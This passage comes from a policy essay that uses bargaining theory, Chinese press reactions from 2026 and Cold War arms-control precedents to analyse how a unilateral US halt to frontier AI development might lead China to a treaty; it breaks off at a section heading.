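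If the leader would rather be left behind than join a two-sided race, its warning becomes a threat that it would prefer not to carry out. It then has to bind itself to resume if the rival races and to stay stopped if the rival doesn't, a kind of commitment Schelling describes as "both a promise and a threat". With Gan's illustrative payoffs, the leader reaches this point when a two-sided race has about a 53% chance of causing catastrophe. Above that level, a rival could ignore a threat to resume unless the leader had bound itself to carry it out.

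An unconditional promise can be enough if the rival races only out of fear. Schelling suggests that a nation about to acquire an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon might renounce it, if it could, to keep a desperate enemy from striking first. A ban on superintelligence could work the same way on a rival with stag-hunt preferences. *Demonstrating Restraint* reaches a similar conclusion about promises not to use powerful AI against adversaries. A state already convinced of the worst would be hard to persuade, but such promises could reassure one that was still unsure. Preventing an attack is easier than getting a treaty, though, because a reassured rival might keep racing.

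Schelling also advises that if only one side can make believable promises, the other side should move first and rely on the promise. So if the United States can bind itself more convincingly than China can, China has a reason to stop first. It isn't obvious that the United States can. American courts and newspapers might expose a broken promise, but a new president might not feel bound by a predecessor's promises.

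### Four ways to commit

Suppose each side collects the prisoner's dilemma payoffs every month and looks two years ahead. Each gets 48 points if both race throughout and 72 if both stop throughout. The table shows what happens under four kinds of commitment if the rival never stops.

| Leader's commitment | Rival's total if it never stops | What the refusal costs the leader | What the leader can still do | What the rival has to believe |
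| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent ban | 96 | 24 | Offer chips or market access | No later government will lift the ban |
| Six-month ban, extended if the rival stops | 60 | 6 | Resume after six months | The leader will extend the ban, but only if the rival stops |
| Conditional halt, with one month to respond | 50 | 1 | Resume after one month | The leader will detect racing and will answer restraint with restraint |
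| Promise to join a treaty once the rival does | 48 | 0 | Race until the rival joins | The leader will follow |

Of the four, only the permanent ban makes refusing (96) better for the rival than stopping at once (72). The ban also leaves the leader worst off if the rival refuses, so it is the strongest evidence that the leader is sincere.

With a six-month ban, the rival does better by stopping at once than by never stopping, but it does better still by racing for six months and signing on the last day, which gets it 78. A deadline may therefore produce a treaty only when it arrives. The ban also has to be fairly short, because if it ran for a year, the rival would do as well by refusing altogether as by stopping at once. And the leader has to offer to extend the ban if the rival stops, because the rival has no reason to stop if the ban ends on the same date either way. Lifland's plan to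 pause, negotiate and resume if talks fail has no fixed date, which gives the United States flexibility but makes the threat vaguer.

The conditional halt leaves the rival the least time to take advantage. If the rival races for the first month and then stops, the leader's month of racing in reply brings the rival's total down to 71, so the rival gains nothing. Much depends on how the leader words the rule. Schelling advised tying a threat to visible acts and leaving as little discretion as possible in carrying it out. If the rule is "We resume if you race", the two sides could argue about what counts as racing. A rule such as "We resume if any of these 40 data centres refuses an inspection" is more arbitrary but harder to dispute.

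The time allowed for a response also has to shrink as the halt goes on, since a rival that keeps adding chips could catch up faster. In Gan's model, a leader that needs ten months to detect cheating can still react in time at the start of a halt, but not after a year, when the rival could catch up in 8.6 months.

Dividing the halt into short renewable periods would reduce how much each side has to trust the other. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to cheat once the other has paid, but if they alternate small gifts, neither risks more than one small gift at a time. A halt that both governments renewed each month would work similarly, as long as each could see within the month what the other was doing. Some AI companies already have a one-sided version of this in safety policies that loosen if rivals keep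 going.

The promise to join later is the safest commitment for the leader and the least convincing. Amodei's support for a pause that includes China is an example from a private citizen. A government that regretted such a promise could avoid keeping it by saying that the inspections were not good enough. If two governments made such promises, each would also be left waiting for the other. The usual solution is a treaty that takes effect for everyone at once, when enough states have ratified it.

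### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways leaders can make a commitment believable to a rival, tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they ensure they will suffer later if they break their word, for example by making a public vow that voters will hold them to. They sink costs when they accept a loss now that they can't recover, whatever happens afterwards. A president who stakes his re-election on keeping AI research halted has tied his hands, and the months of research his country has already given up are sunk costs.

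In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. Sunk costs show how much a state cares without changing what it will want to do next, whereas tied hands change its later incentives, so a leader who has misjudged the rival cannot easily back out. A president who had paused AI development and vowed to resume on 1 June unless China signed a treaty might have to restart a race that neither country wanted.

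A halt doesn't fit neatly into either category. The country gives up progress each month and can resume development at any time. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) uses the term "installment costs" for costs that a state will incur in the future whatever its rival does. Quek points out that if the state might stop bearing these costs, it may need to tie its hands as well. Announcing a two-year halt is therefore much weaker evidence than having halted for two years.

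Quek's fourth type is reducible costs, which a state pays now but can recover if it does what it said it would. For instance, a government could build expensive inspection centres that would be useful only under a treaty. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more believable than a free one even when they were low, while the other three types did so only when they were high. The experiments were not about AI, but they suggest that small early steps might persuade more if the money would be wasted without a treaty.

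One act can both impose a sunk cost and change the actor's later incentives. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilizing an army costs money whether or not war follows, and also makes fighting more attractive by improving the chance of winning. A long halt also has a cost, but its effect on incentives is nearly the opposite, because it uses up the leader's lead and so makes a later race less attractive to the leader. This makes the promise to stay stopped more credible and the threat to resume less credible. Buying more chips during the halt would have the opposite effect on both.

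It is unclear how often governments tie their hands. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled continually seeing his ideas in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. But Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states avoid tying their hands and keep their exits open. If they do so even when promising to defend allies, a country that goes first with an AI halt will probably be reluctant to make it irreversible.

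### When both sides are stuck

The house buyer gets his price only if the seller has not made a bet of her own. If she has bet that she will accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale, even though both would have preferred one.

The economist Vincent Crawford modelled this danger in 1982. In his model, both sides make demands without knowing how costly it will be for the other to back down. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reports Crawford's finding that the talks can fail, and that some risk of failure is unavoidable when high costs of backing down are unlikely. If each side expects the other to give way easily, both have reason to try a tough demand, and occasionally neither can then retreat. For example, Washington might vow never to halt without inspections of military sites while Beijing vows never to allow them, each assuming that the other is posturing.

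In the model in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2023), an extreme demand makes the other side more stubborn, because a side loses more the further it backs down from its own demand. Suppose both sides publicly insist on 60 of a treaty's 100 points, and each loses one point of prestige for every point it concedes. A side that gives in gets 40 points but loses 20 for the retreat, which leaves 20. If both had insisted on 70, a side that gave in would get 30 and lose 40, which leaves −10, so it would prefer a deadlock that gave it nothing.

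Dutta finds that bargainers agree immediately if they know each other well enough to abandon a mutually bad course. The United States and China have had little practice at this in AI. Schelling suggests helping an opponent reinterpret its earlier position in a way that lets it concede. Because "pacing" has no agreed meaning, both governments could say they had got what they demanded, but this vagueness would also make a threat to resume less believable.

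### What is hard to undo

Idle chips can be running again within days, and stored model weights (the files that contain a trained model) let a company resume where it stopped. Restarting may get easier during a halt. In Gan's scenario, the leader takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it pauses for three years at the start but keeps adding chips, it then needs only 3.6 months. A rival that raced throughout would pass the level at which the leader paused, but would still reach the higher level after the leader.

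This makes the threat to resume very believable, at least if the leader is willing to accept the danger. It should also worry a rival that has stopped, because the leader could break its promise and finish before the rival had time to respond. To make its promise more convincing, the leader could also stop adding chips.

Dismantling data centres would slow a restart, and satellites could detect it. Dispersing research teams would also slow a restart, though some researchers might join the rival. Deleting model weights is a poor commitment because nobody can prove that no copy survives. The leader would lose something valuable without gaining much credibility, which Schelling calls a needless surrender of flexibility.

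A statute is harder to reverse than a presidential order, since Congress has to vote in public to repeal it. But it works by making a restart politically damaging, and Schelling notes that a penalty binds only if it is larger than the gain from breaking the commitment. A president who expects superintelligence to settle the balance of power may be willing to lose an election over it. The more a government values winning the race, the more its rival will want physical obstacles as well as laws.

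A halt that is easy to reverse is safer to offer, but whether it is also more persuasive depends on the rival's motives. If China were racing because it feared an American breakthrough, a halt that was hard to undo would reassure it. If China hoped to overtake the United States during the halt, only a halt that the United States could end quickly would give China a reason to stop.

Ideally, the leader could restart easily if the rival raced but not if the rival stopped. A law could permit new training runs only after a court or inspectorate had found that China was still racing. Giving an outside party control over the chips would be a stronger constraint. But if China had to approve a restart, the leader could no longer threaten to resume, even though its promise not to restart if China stopped would be secure. A neutral inspectorate could control the chips instead, though China would then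 have a strong reason to press it not to release them. Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet, because the seller could pay the third person to cancel it.

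## How a rival reads the leader's restraint

A halt by Washington can influence Beijing only through how Chinese leaders interpret it, however well it is designed. They could find out that American companies had stopped training stronger models, but they would have to guess why, and their response would depend on that guess.

| Reading | What the rival thinks the leader is doing | What the rival would probably do |
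| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakness | Stopping because of technical, financial or political trouble | Keep going and wait for more concessions |
| Goodwill | Accepting a loss to make both sides safer | Slow down too, if it also fears the race |
| Lock-in | Freezing the ranking while it is on top | Refuse any limit and build up its own chips and models |

A rival keeps racing whether it reads the leader's restraint as weakness or as an attempt to lock in a lead, but the evidence that would change its mind is different in each case. If China thought the Americans had stopped because they were stuck, proof that they could easily have continued might impress it. If China suspected them of trying to lock in a lead, it would already believe they were strong, and the same proof could make it more suspicious.

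### When a concession reassures

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd models states that are each unsure whether the other would return cooperation or exploit it. A cautious state has the stag-hunt preferences described earlier, and an aggressor has those of the prisoner's dilemma. A concession reassures a rival if it is large enough that an aggressor would not make it, but small enough that a cautious state can take the risk.

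Suppose a cautious leader loses 2 points for each month it halts, and an aggressive leader loses 5 because it cares more about staying ahead. If the halt persuades the rival to stop, the cautious leader gains 20 points from being safer, and the aggressive leader gains 30 from racing against a rival that has stopped. The aggressive leader would halt for less than six months just to appear cautious, while the cautious leader would be willing to halt for up to ten. So the rival could tell which kind of leader it faced only if the halt lasted between six and ten months.

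These numbers are invented, but they show why a convincing halt might have to use up much of a six-to-nine-month lead. If the rival had only a 50% chance of responding, both limits would fall by half, and a halt of three to five months would be enough.

There may also be no halt that is long enough to convince the rival and short enough for a cautious leader to accept. If deceiving the rival were worth 50 points to the aggressive leader, it would fake a halt of up to ten months, and a cautious leader would not accept a longer one. A government that expects superintelligence to settle the balance of power might value the deception that highly, but it would probably also lose more from each month of delay. If it lost 10 points a month instead of 5, it would fake a halt of at most five months, and a longer one would be convincing again.

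### How the same halt can confirm opposite beliefs

The states in Kydd's model draw correct conclusions from what they see, but even logical observers can disagree after the same halt if they started with different beliefs. Suppose a cautious American government is three times as likely to halt as an aggressive one. A Chinese official who thought there was a 50% chance that Washington was cautious would raise that to 75%. A colleague who started at 10% would reach only 25%, and would probably still advise racing. The colleague would need two more independent signals of the same strength to reach 75%.

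Real officials may be harder to persuade. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis argued that people tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe about an adversary. An official who thinks a state is hostile may take its concession as a trick or a sign that pressure is working, while one who thinks the state is frightened may take the same concession as proof that it wants to leave the race. Each becomes more confident in what they already believed. Jervis thought this was sometimes reasonable, because nobody can interpret an ambiguous act without some prior belief, and hostile states do sometimes make tactical concessions.

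In 1956, the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, attributed the cut to economic need and said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. Ole Holsti, who described this example in a 1962 study of Dulles, found that when Dulles saw less hostility from Moscow, he generally credited Soviet weakness and did not revise his view of Soviet intentions. Soviet officials were similarly suspicious when the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969.

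### Who makes the proposal

A rival may also discount a proposal because of who made it. In 1986, the psychologists Constance Stillinger and Lee Ross and their colleagues asked passers-by in California about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to halve their long-range nuclear weapons immediately and eliminate the rest over about 15 years. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had proposed the plan, but the researchers varied who they said had proposed it and counted only people who said they had not heard of it.

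| Supposed author | People who thought the plan was even-handed or favoured the United States |
| --- | --- |
| President Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed strategic analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

People tend to value a proposal less when it comes from an adversary, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. In a 2002 study by Ifat Maoz and colleagues, Israeli Jews rated an Israeli peace proposal lower if they thought Palestinians had written it. Some of this devaluation may be reasonable, because an adversary is unlikely to propose something that hurts its own side.

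Another of the Stanford group's experiments is closer to the question of going first. Students were pressing Stanford to sell its shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. They compared two plans: selling some of the shares immediately, or selling all of them if apartheid had not ended within two years. When the researchers said the university was about to adopt the two-year plan, 85% of the students thought the immediate sale was the bigger concession. When the researchers said the university was about to adopt the immediate sale, 40% thought so. When neither plan was on offer, 69% did.

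The students may have assumed that the university would choose whichever plan required less of it. Whatever their reason, they valued a concession less once they were about to get it. Beijing might likewise value an American halt much less after it happens than while Washington is refusing it.

These experiments all tested proposals, whereas a lasting halt lets a rival judge what the leader does, and officials with access to intelligence can learn more about it than a passer-by can. Given the 80% figure, a proposal from a neutral author might also avoid most of the suspicion. Joint authorship might help too. In March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese experts met Western scientists in Beijing, and the two groups signed a joint statement on red lines that no AI system should cross.

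### The Chinese response in September 2026

The American calls in September to slow down are the closest thing to a test of how China would interpret restraint, but press reports mixed up who was responding to what.

| Date | Who spoke | Subject | Main point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 September | Commerce Ministry | US accusations about distillation | The United States seeks "technological hegemony" |
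| 13 September | Global Times | Amodei's essay | The essay is a "Cold War playbook" |
| 14 September | Foreign Ministry | The slowdown calls and Amodei's remarks on China | "Fear-mongering" and confrontation hamper AI governance |
| 15 September | Foreign Ministry | The same calls, and AI risks | China takes the risks seriously |
| 16 September | Experts in the Global Times | The American debate | Both American camps want to contain China |

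Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the Commerce Ministry made the remark three days before Amodei's essay appeared, although Stan presented it as a reply to him. The ministry was rejecting American claims that Chinese companies had copied American models on an industrial scale. In the same statement, it offered "constructive and professional discussions" with the United States on AI.

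The "Cold War playbook" line came from the Global Times, a state-run tabloid, not a ministry. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), called the piece an editorial. The Chinese text, which Beijing Daily reposted as *Targeting China's AI! America's "Tech Right" Serves Up a Cold War Script* (2026), credits the Global Times' social media account. It accepts that losing control of AI is a danger to all humanity, but objects that Amodei would first hold China back to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown, with conditions.

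That description of Amodei's plan is hostile but not far-fetched. A separate news report, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), quotes his hope that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". A Chinese reader could believe that Amodei sincerely feared AI and still conclude, correctly, that he wanted China to fall further behind.

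The Chinese Foreign Ministry was more cautious. In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026), Reuters asked about the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance, without mentioning Amodei or a slowdown.

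A Fortune story reposted as *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) presented Guo's remarks as a rejection of a slowdown. The Associated Press story on ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), presented them as an objection to the proposed curbs on China. His words fit either interpretation, so reports that Beijing dismissed warnings about AI itself as fearmongering go beyond what he said.

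Bloomberg then asked the ministry to clarify. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript for 15 September 2026, Guo said that China took AI's risks seriously and that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". He pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, released the day before. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) adds that he wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and thought no country or company could solve the problem alone. He neither accepted nor rejected a mutual slowdown.

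### The experts and the researchers

Most of the experts quoted in Chinese state media suspected that American talk of restraint was meant to lock in an American lead. In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms expert Ma Jihua said that American officials wanted to preserve American dominance and that the companies' talk of slowing down was a way to pressure China. On this view, Americans who want a slowdown and those who oppose one share the same aim. Ma also predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that commercial motives played a part, since Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's.

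Chinese commentators were suspicious of Anthropic before Amodei's September essay, so they already had an explanation when the company proposed a slowdown that month. *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (The Decoder, 2026) notes that Anthropic published its May paper on extending the American lead in the middle of Trump's visit to China. Six days later, *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026) dismissed the paper as an attempt to protect the company's profits.

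On 13 September, in *America Tried to Suffocate China and Suddenly Lost Its Own Breath* (2026), Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, described Amodei's call for an AI slowdown as a sign of weakness. He wrote that Amodei had rushed ahead until AI systems showed signs of turning against people, a problem he could not handle. The next day, in *Amodei Wants to Turn an AI Slowdown into a Cage for China* (2026), Hu accepted that Amodei wanted to reduce the danger but argued that he also wanted to confine Chinese AI.

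Hu's first column shows how a rival can believe the danger is real without feeling threatened. He compared American AI to an overgrown brain with a feeble body, short of electricity, factories and useful work. He thought Chinese AI was developing more healthily. A Chinese official who agreed with Hu would take an American halt as evidence only about American AI and keep developing China's own. Some countries in Brandt's climate model respond similarly, learning nothing about their own danger from an early cut in emissions.

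*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Commenters on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him. Zhang thinks many Chinese observers miss how sincere American AI leaders are because they look for commercial or political motives. A Chinese acquaintance of Zhang's who had worked around AI for years could hardly believe that Amodei supported export controls simply because he wanted democracies to win.

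A halt by American companies could still affect Liu's reasons for continuing. He wrote that if he slowed down, other companies' models would advance anyway and make his skills obsolete. He also wants the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and doesn't trust American companies to provide it. If those companies stopped, his first reason would be weaker, though he would still have Chinese competitors. His second would also be weaker if he believed the halt would last.

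Some Chinese readers were more sympathetic. Hu acknowledged that people he respected in Chinese technology circles saw Amodei's September proposal as an effort to protect humanity. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that in January an influential Chinese technology account had earnestly summarized an Amodei essay on AI's dangers. That essay also opposed selling chips to China, so Amodei's support for export controls cannot by itself explain the angrier reaction in September. By then, Washington had accused Chinese companies of distillation, and the essay had become world news shortly before a summit.

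However, a rival can take an interest in AI safety without supporting a slowdown. On 2 December, two days after Amodei's second essay, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao wanted rules to make AI trustworthy without holding back its development. Gao was answering general calls from OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down, so his remarks are not clear evidence of how China received the new essay.

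### Why a real halt might be read differently

China was reacting to a company's proposal, which the company's own government rejected. Even if China had trusted Amodei completely, he could not have promised that the United States would stop.

Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) points out that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares to the public. In Kydd's terms, the call did not separate a cautious leader from an aggressive one, because either could easily have made it. A real halt would be much harder to explain that way, and would prove Ma's prediction wrong.

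Amodei had also combined his call with proposals for tighter export controls and other measures against Chinese developers. Beijing's newspapers and experts were therefore responding to a package that included new restrictions on China, so we cannot infer from their response how they would have received an American halt on its own. The analyst Lian Jye Su stated the objection narrowly in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), saying that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

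The episode shows that a halt would have to overcome an explanation Chinese commentators already have, that American restraint is meant to lock in the American lead. Anthropic's own papers support part of that explanation. If Washington halted while tightening chip controls, the commentators could reuse nearly every argument from September, except the claim that the Americans would never stop.

### Conduct that would separate the readings

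China could learn more from what the United States did after halting than from the announcement of the halt. The table lists what the leader would do under each motive.

| Event after the halt | Leader acting from goodwill | Leader seeking lock-in | Leader acting from weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its technical or financial troubles end | Stays stopped while its offer is open | Stays stopped while its lead is safe | Starts again |
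| The rival catches up a little but obeys the terms | Stays stopped | Restarts or adds new controls | Restarts if it can |
| The rival offers an equal halt with inspections | Accepts, and opens its own laboratories | Demands terms that guarantee its lead | Accepts, but may leave once it recovers |

Washington could show its reasons for halting without waiting for events to reveal them. To show that it was not acting from weakness, it could halt when its companies were well funded and had a stronger training run ready to start, and let inspectors confirm that the chips were idle. To answer the suspicion that it was trying to lock in its lead, it could open American laboratories to the same inspections it wanted in China and stop adding to its own stock of chips.

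China's reading of a halt would also depend on the terms for restarting. If the United States said it would resume whenever its lead fell below three months, China would have good reason to see the halt as a way to preserve that lead. If the United States said it would resume only if China refused inspections by a certain date, China could keep the halt going by accepting them. Lifland's condition for resuming is vaguer and would be harder for China to test.

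Export controls are the most difficult part. A cautious leader might keep them so it could recover if China cheated, and a leader seeking lock-in would keep them to stay ahead, so China could not tell the two apart. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. The United States could publish a schedule for easing the controls in return for verified Chinese restraint. It would keep its leverage at first, and China could check whether the United States honoured each step.

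Even that schedule would eventually reduce the American advantage in compute. Accepting a smaller advantage would be convincing evidence of goodwill, because a leader seeking lock-in would refuse to do so. It would also use up some of the leverage that supporters of a deal-only approach want to save for the treaty.

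## What followed when states disarmed first or armed first, 1958 to 1991

No leading country has halted its AI development, so nobody knows how a rival would respond to one that did. The closest precedents come from the Cold War. Several times between 1958 and 1991, the United States or the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons or gave weapons up without a treaty. At other times, they built weapons they said they would trade away.

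| Case | What the first mover did | On what conditions | What the other side did | Treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | The Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests | The United States and Britain had to stop too | Finished a series of tests, then stopped for almost three years | None, and testing resumed in 1961 |
| Kennedy's pledge, 1963 | The United States gave up tests in the atmosphere | Other countries had to refrain too | Accepted a limited ban it had been rejecting | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 |
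| Biological weapons, 1969 | The United States renounced them | None | Signed a ban and secretly expanded its own programme | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
| Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985–87 | The Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests | The United States had to join, but the Soviet halt continued when it did not | Kept testing | None at the time |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | The United States withdrew most of them | None, though it invited a reply | Announced similar cuts eight days later | None |
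| Safeguard, 1969–72 | The United States began building missile defences | It would accept limits if the Soviet Union did | Agreed to limits | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 |
| NATO's dual-track decision, 1979–87 | NATO prepared to deploy 572 missiles in Europe | The number would depend on talks | Walked out in 1983 and came back in 1985 | INF Treaty, 1987 |

### Three years without tests

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. President Eisenhower complained about the timing and went ahead with the American series. As McDonnell recounts in *Working with the Adversary* (2023), Eisenhower also ordered more tests than planned because he thought he might announce a pause afterwards.

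The Soviet Union then resumed testing, with 17 tests in September and October and two more in the first days of November, after the moratorium was supposed to have begun. So both countries sped up just before they stopped. AI companies would have the same incentive if a government announced a halt months in advance.

The Soviet announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to Burr and Montford (2003) in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told Eisenhower that as long as the United States insisted on its freedom to test, Moscow would face little pressure to accept American proposals. In August, scientists from both sides concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished their report, Eisenhower answered the Soviet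 announcement by offering to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did too.

In this case the Soviet Union went first, although its weapons were worse than America's. A halt might have preserved the American lead, which is why McDonnell finds the Soviet offer puzzling. American officials disagreed about which side a halt would help, but they could hardly accuse Moscow of trying to lock in a lead it did not have. Because China is behind in AI, a Chinese halt would likewise be easier to trust today than an American one.

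The talks on a permanent ban soon ran into trouble over verification. In January 1959, new American data suggested that the monitoring network could reliably detect only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. The United States therefore wanted more inspections on Soviet territory, and by the early 1960s it was asking for about 20 a year. The Soviet Union would usually accept three. Burr and Montford note that the 1959 data, which helped to block the treaty, turned out to be wrong.

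Moscow had exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver, and it resisted inspections partly because it feared exposure, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors would have found his country "in a relatively weak position". The weaker side in an AI race might also resist inspections because they would reveal how little it had.

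The moratorium continued after most of the hope for a treaty had faded. By February 1959, a senior State Department official was telling colleagues that the main American aim was now to avoid blame if the talks failed. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear lessons unlearned* describes the halt as fragile from the beginning, with the weapons establishments pushing hard to resume testing.

In April 1961, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would have been too embarrassing. But a month later, Robert Komer, a White House aide, argued that the risk of secret Soviet tests would keep growing as long as the United States refrained from testing. Fear of cheating weakened American support for the testing halt even though nobody had found any.

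Khrushchev ended the moratorium during a crisis over Berlin. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing and carried out the first test two days later. The United States followed within two weeks, but it had prepared its tests hastily and without good instruments, and it learned little from them. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, compared with the 231 atmospheric tests that they and Britain had carried out in the six years up to 1958.

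Lifland's plan to pause, negotiate and resume if the talks fail carries the same risk. A country can keep the right to restart and still lose ground if its rival has prepared to restart and it has not. The moratorium also shows that more time may not help much. Negotiators had almost three years, several times what an American AI halt would give, and they still could not agree on inspections.

### Kennedy's speech and the treaty of 1963

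On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union in a speech at American University in Washington. He pledged that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt". Eight weeks later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

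In his 1967 article "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a real-world trial of the idea behind GRIT. Soviet newspapers printed Kennedy's speech in full, and Khrushchev welcomed it and said he would stop producing strategic bombers. Each side dropped a minor objection at the United Nations. The two sides signed a hotline agreement on 20 June and the test ban in August, and in October Kennedy approved a wheat sale to the Soviet Union. Etzioni concluded that the Soviet Union had answered American steps in kind and that tension had fallen, as the theory predicted.

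The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* extends the list to matching cuts in defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of material for nuclear weapons. It also says Etzioni overlooked the steps that continued under President Johnson.

It is harder to say how much of this Kennedy's pledge caused. In the same speech, he announced that the three governments had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow. Since 1959, the United States had been proposing a ban that left out underground tests. The Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and they had been exchanging secret messages. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which was about to build its own bomb. W. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, believed Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate Beijing.

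The pledge also gave up little, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the year before and needed time to study the results. Etzioni acknowledged that Kennedy's step was more of a gesture than a sacrifice. It probably mainly affected timing and mood. Burr and Montford credit the secret messages and the speech together with breaking the ice.

The secret messages may explain why this public gesture worked when an earlier one had failed. In July 1955, Eisenhower surprised the Soviet delegation at a summit by proposing that each country let the other photograph it from the air. The Soviet Union rejected the idea within two weeks. American bases were already well known and Soviet ones were not, so the United States had far more to gain. McDonnell thinks Eisenhower wanted a propaganda win, and advises governments not to negotiate in public. GRIT depends on public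 announcements, but Kennedy's success suggests that they work better after private preparation.

The three governments reached a treaty by leaving out underground tests, which they could not agree on. Those tests stayed legal and became routine, and the arms race went on. The American military chiefs accepted the treaty only on conditions about further testing and better monitoring. An AI treaty could likewise allow a race to continue if it banned the largest training runs, which are relatively easy to find, and left companies free to make smaller ones more efficient.

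### Weapons their owners could spare

Nixon's decision on biological weapons is the best historical case for stopping first. In November 1969, he renounced them without asking for anything in return, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. He also supported a British draft treaty. The Soviet Union had insisted that any ban cover chemical weapons too, but in 1971 it agreed to deal with biological weapons separately. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

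Nixon did not give up much by renouncing biological weapons. His advisers thought the weapons were slow and unpredictable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from a large American programme how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it almost at once, building up a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. President Yeltsin of Russia admitted its existence in 1992. So the American example helped persuade the Soviet Union to sign the convention but not to comply with it. The United States could survive being cheated because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that halted AI might have nothing comparable to protect it if its rival secretly built superintelligence.

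In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union both agreed to cut short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and remove similar weapons from its ships. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with matching cuts and some additional ones. Neither side negotiated the details or inspected the other's work. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* presents these moves as an alternative model for arms control. One drawback is that outsiders still cannot be sure how many weapons Russia dismantled.

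Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, explain why Moscow answered Bush so quickly. Small teams worked on the policy in both capitals, and Washington excluded the State Department until the last moment. More importantly, Moscow's reasons were close to Washington's. As the Soviet Union broke up, its leaders feared losing control of nuclear weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus, so they already wanted to withdraw them when Bush gave them a good occasion.

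This is the closest parallel to what supporters of an AI halt hope for, because Soviet leaders were more worried about losing control of their own weapons than about what the Americans would do with theirs. If officials in Beijing came to feel the same way about Chinese models, they might respond quickly to an American halt. However, both countries still had thousands of long-range nuclear weapons after the cuts, and a halt to frontier AI would not leave either side with such a reserve.

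### When nobody replied

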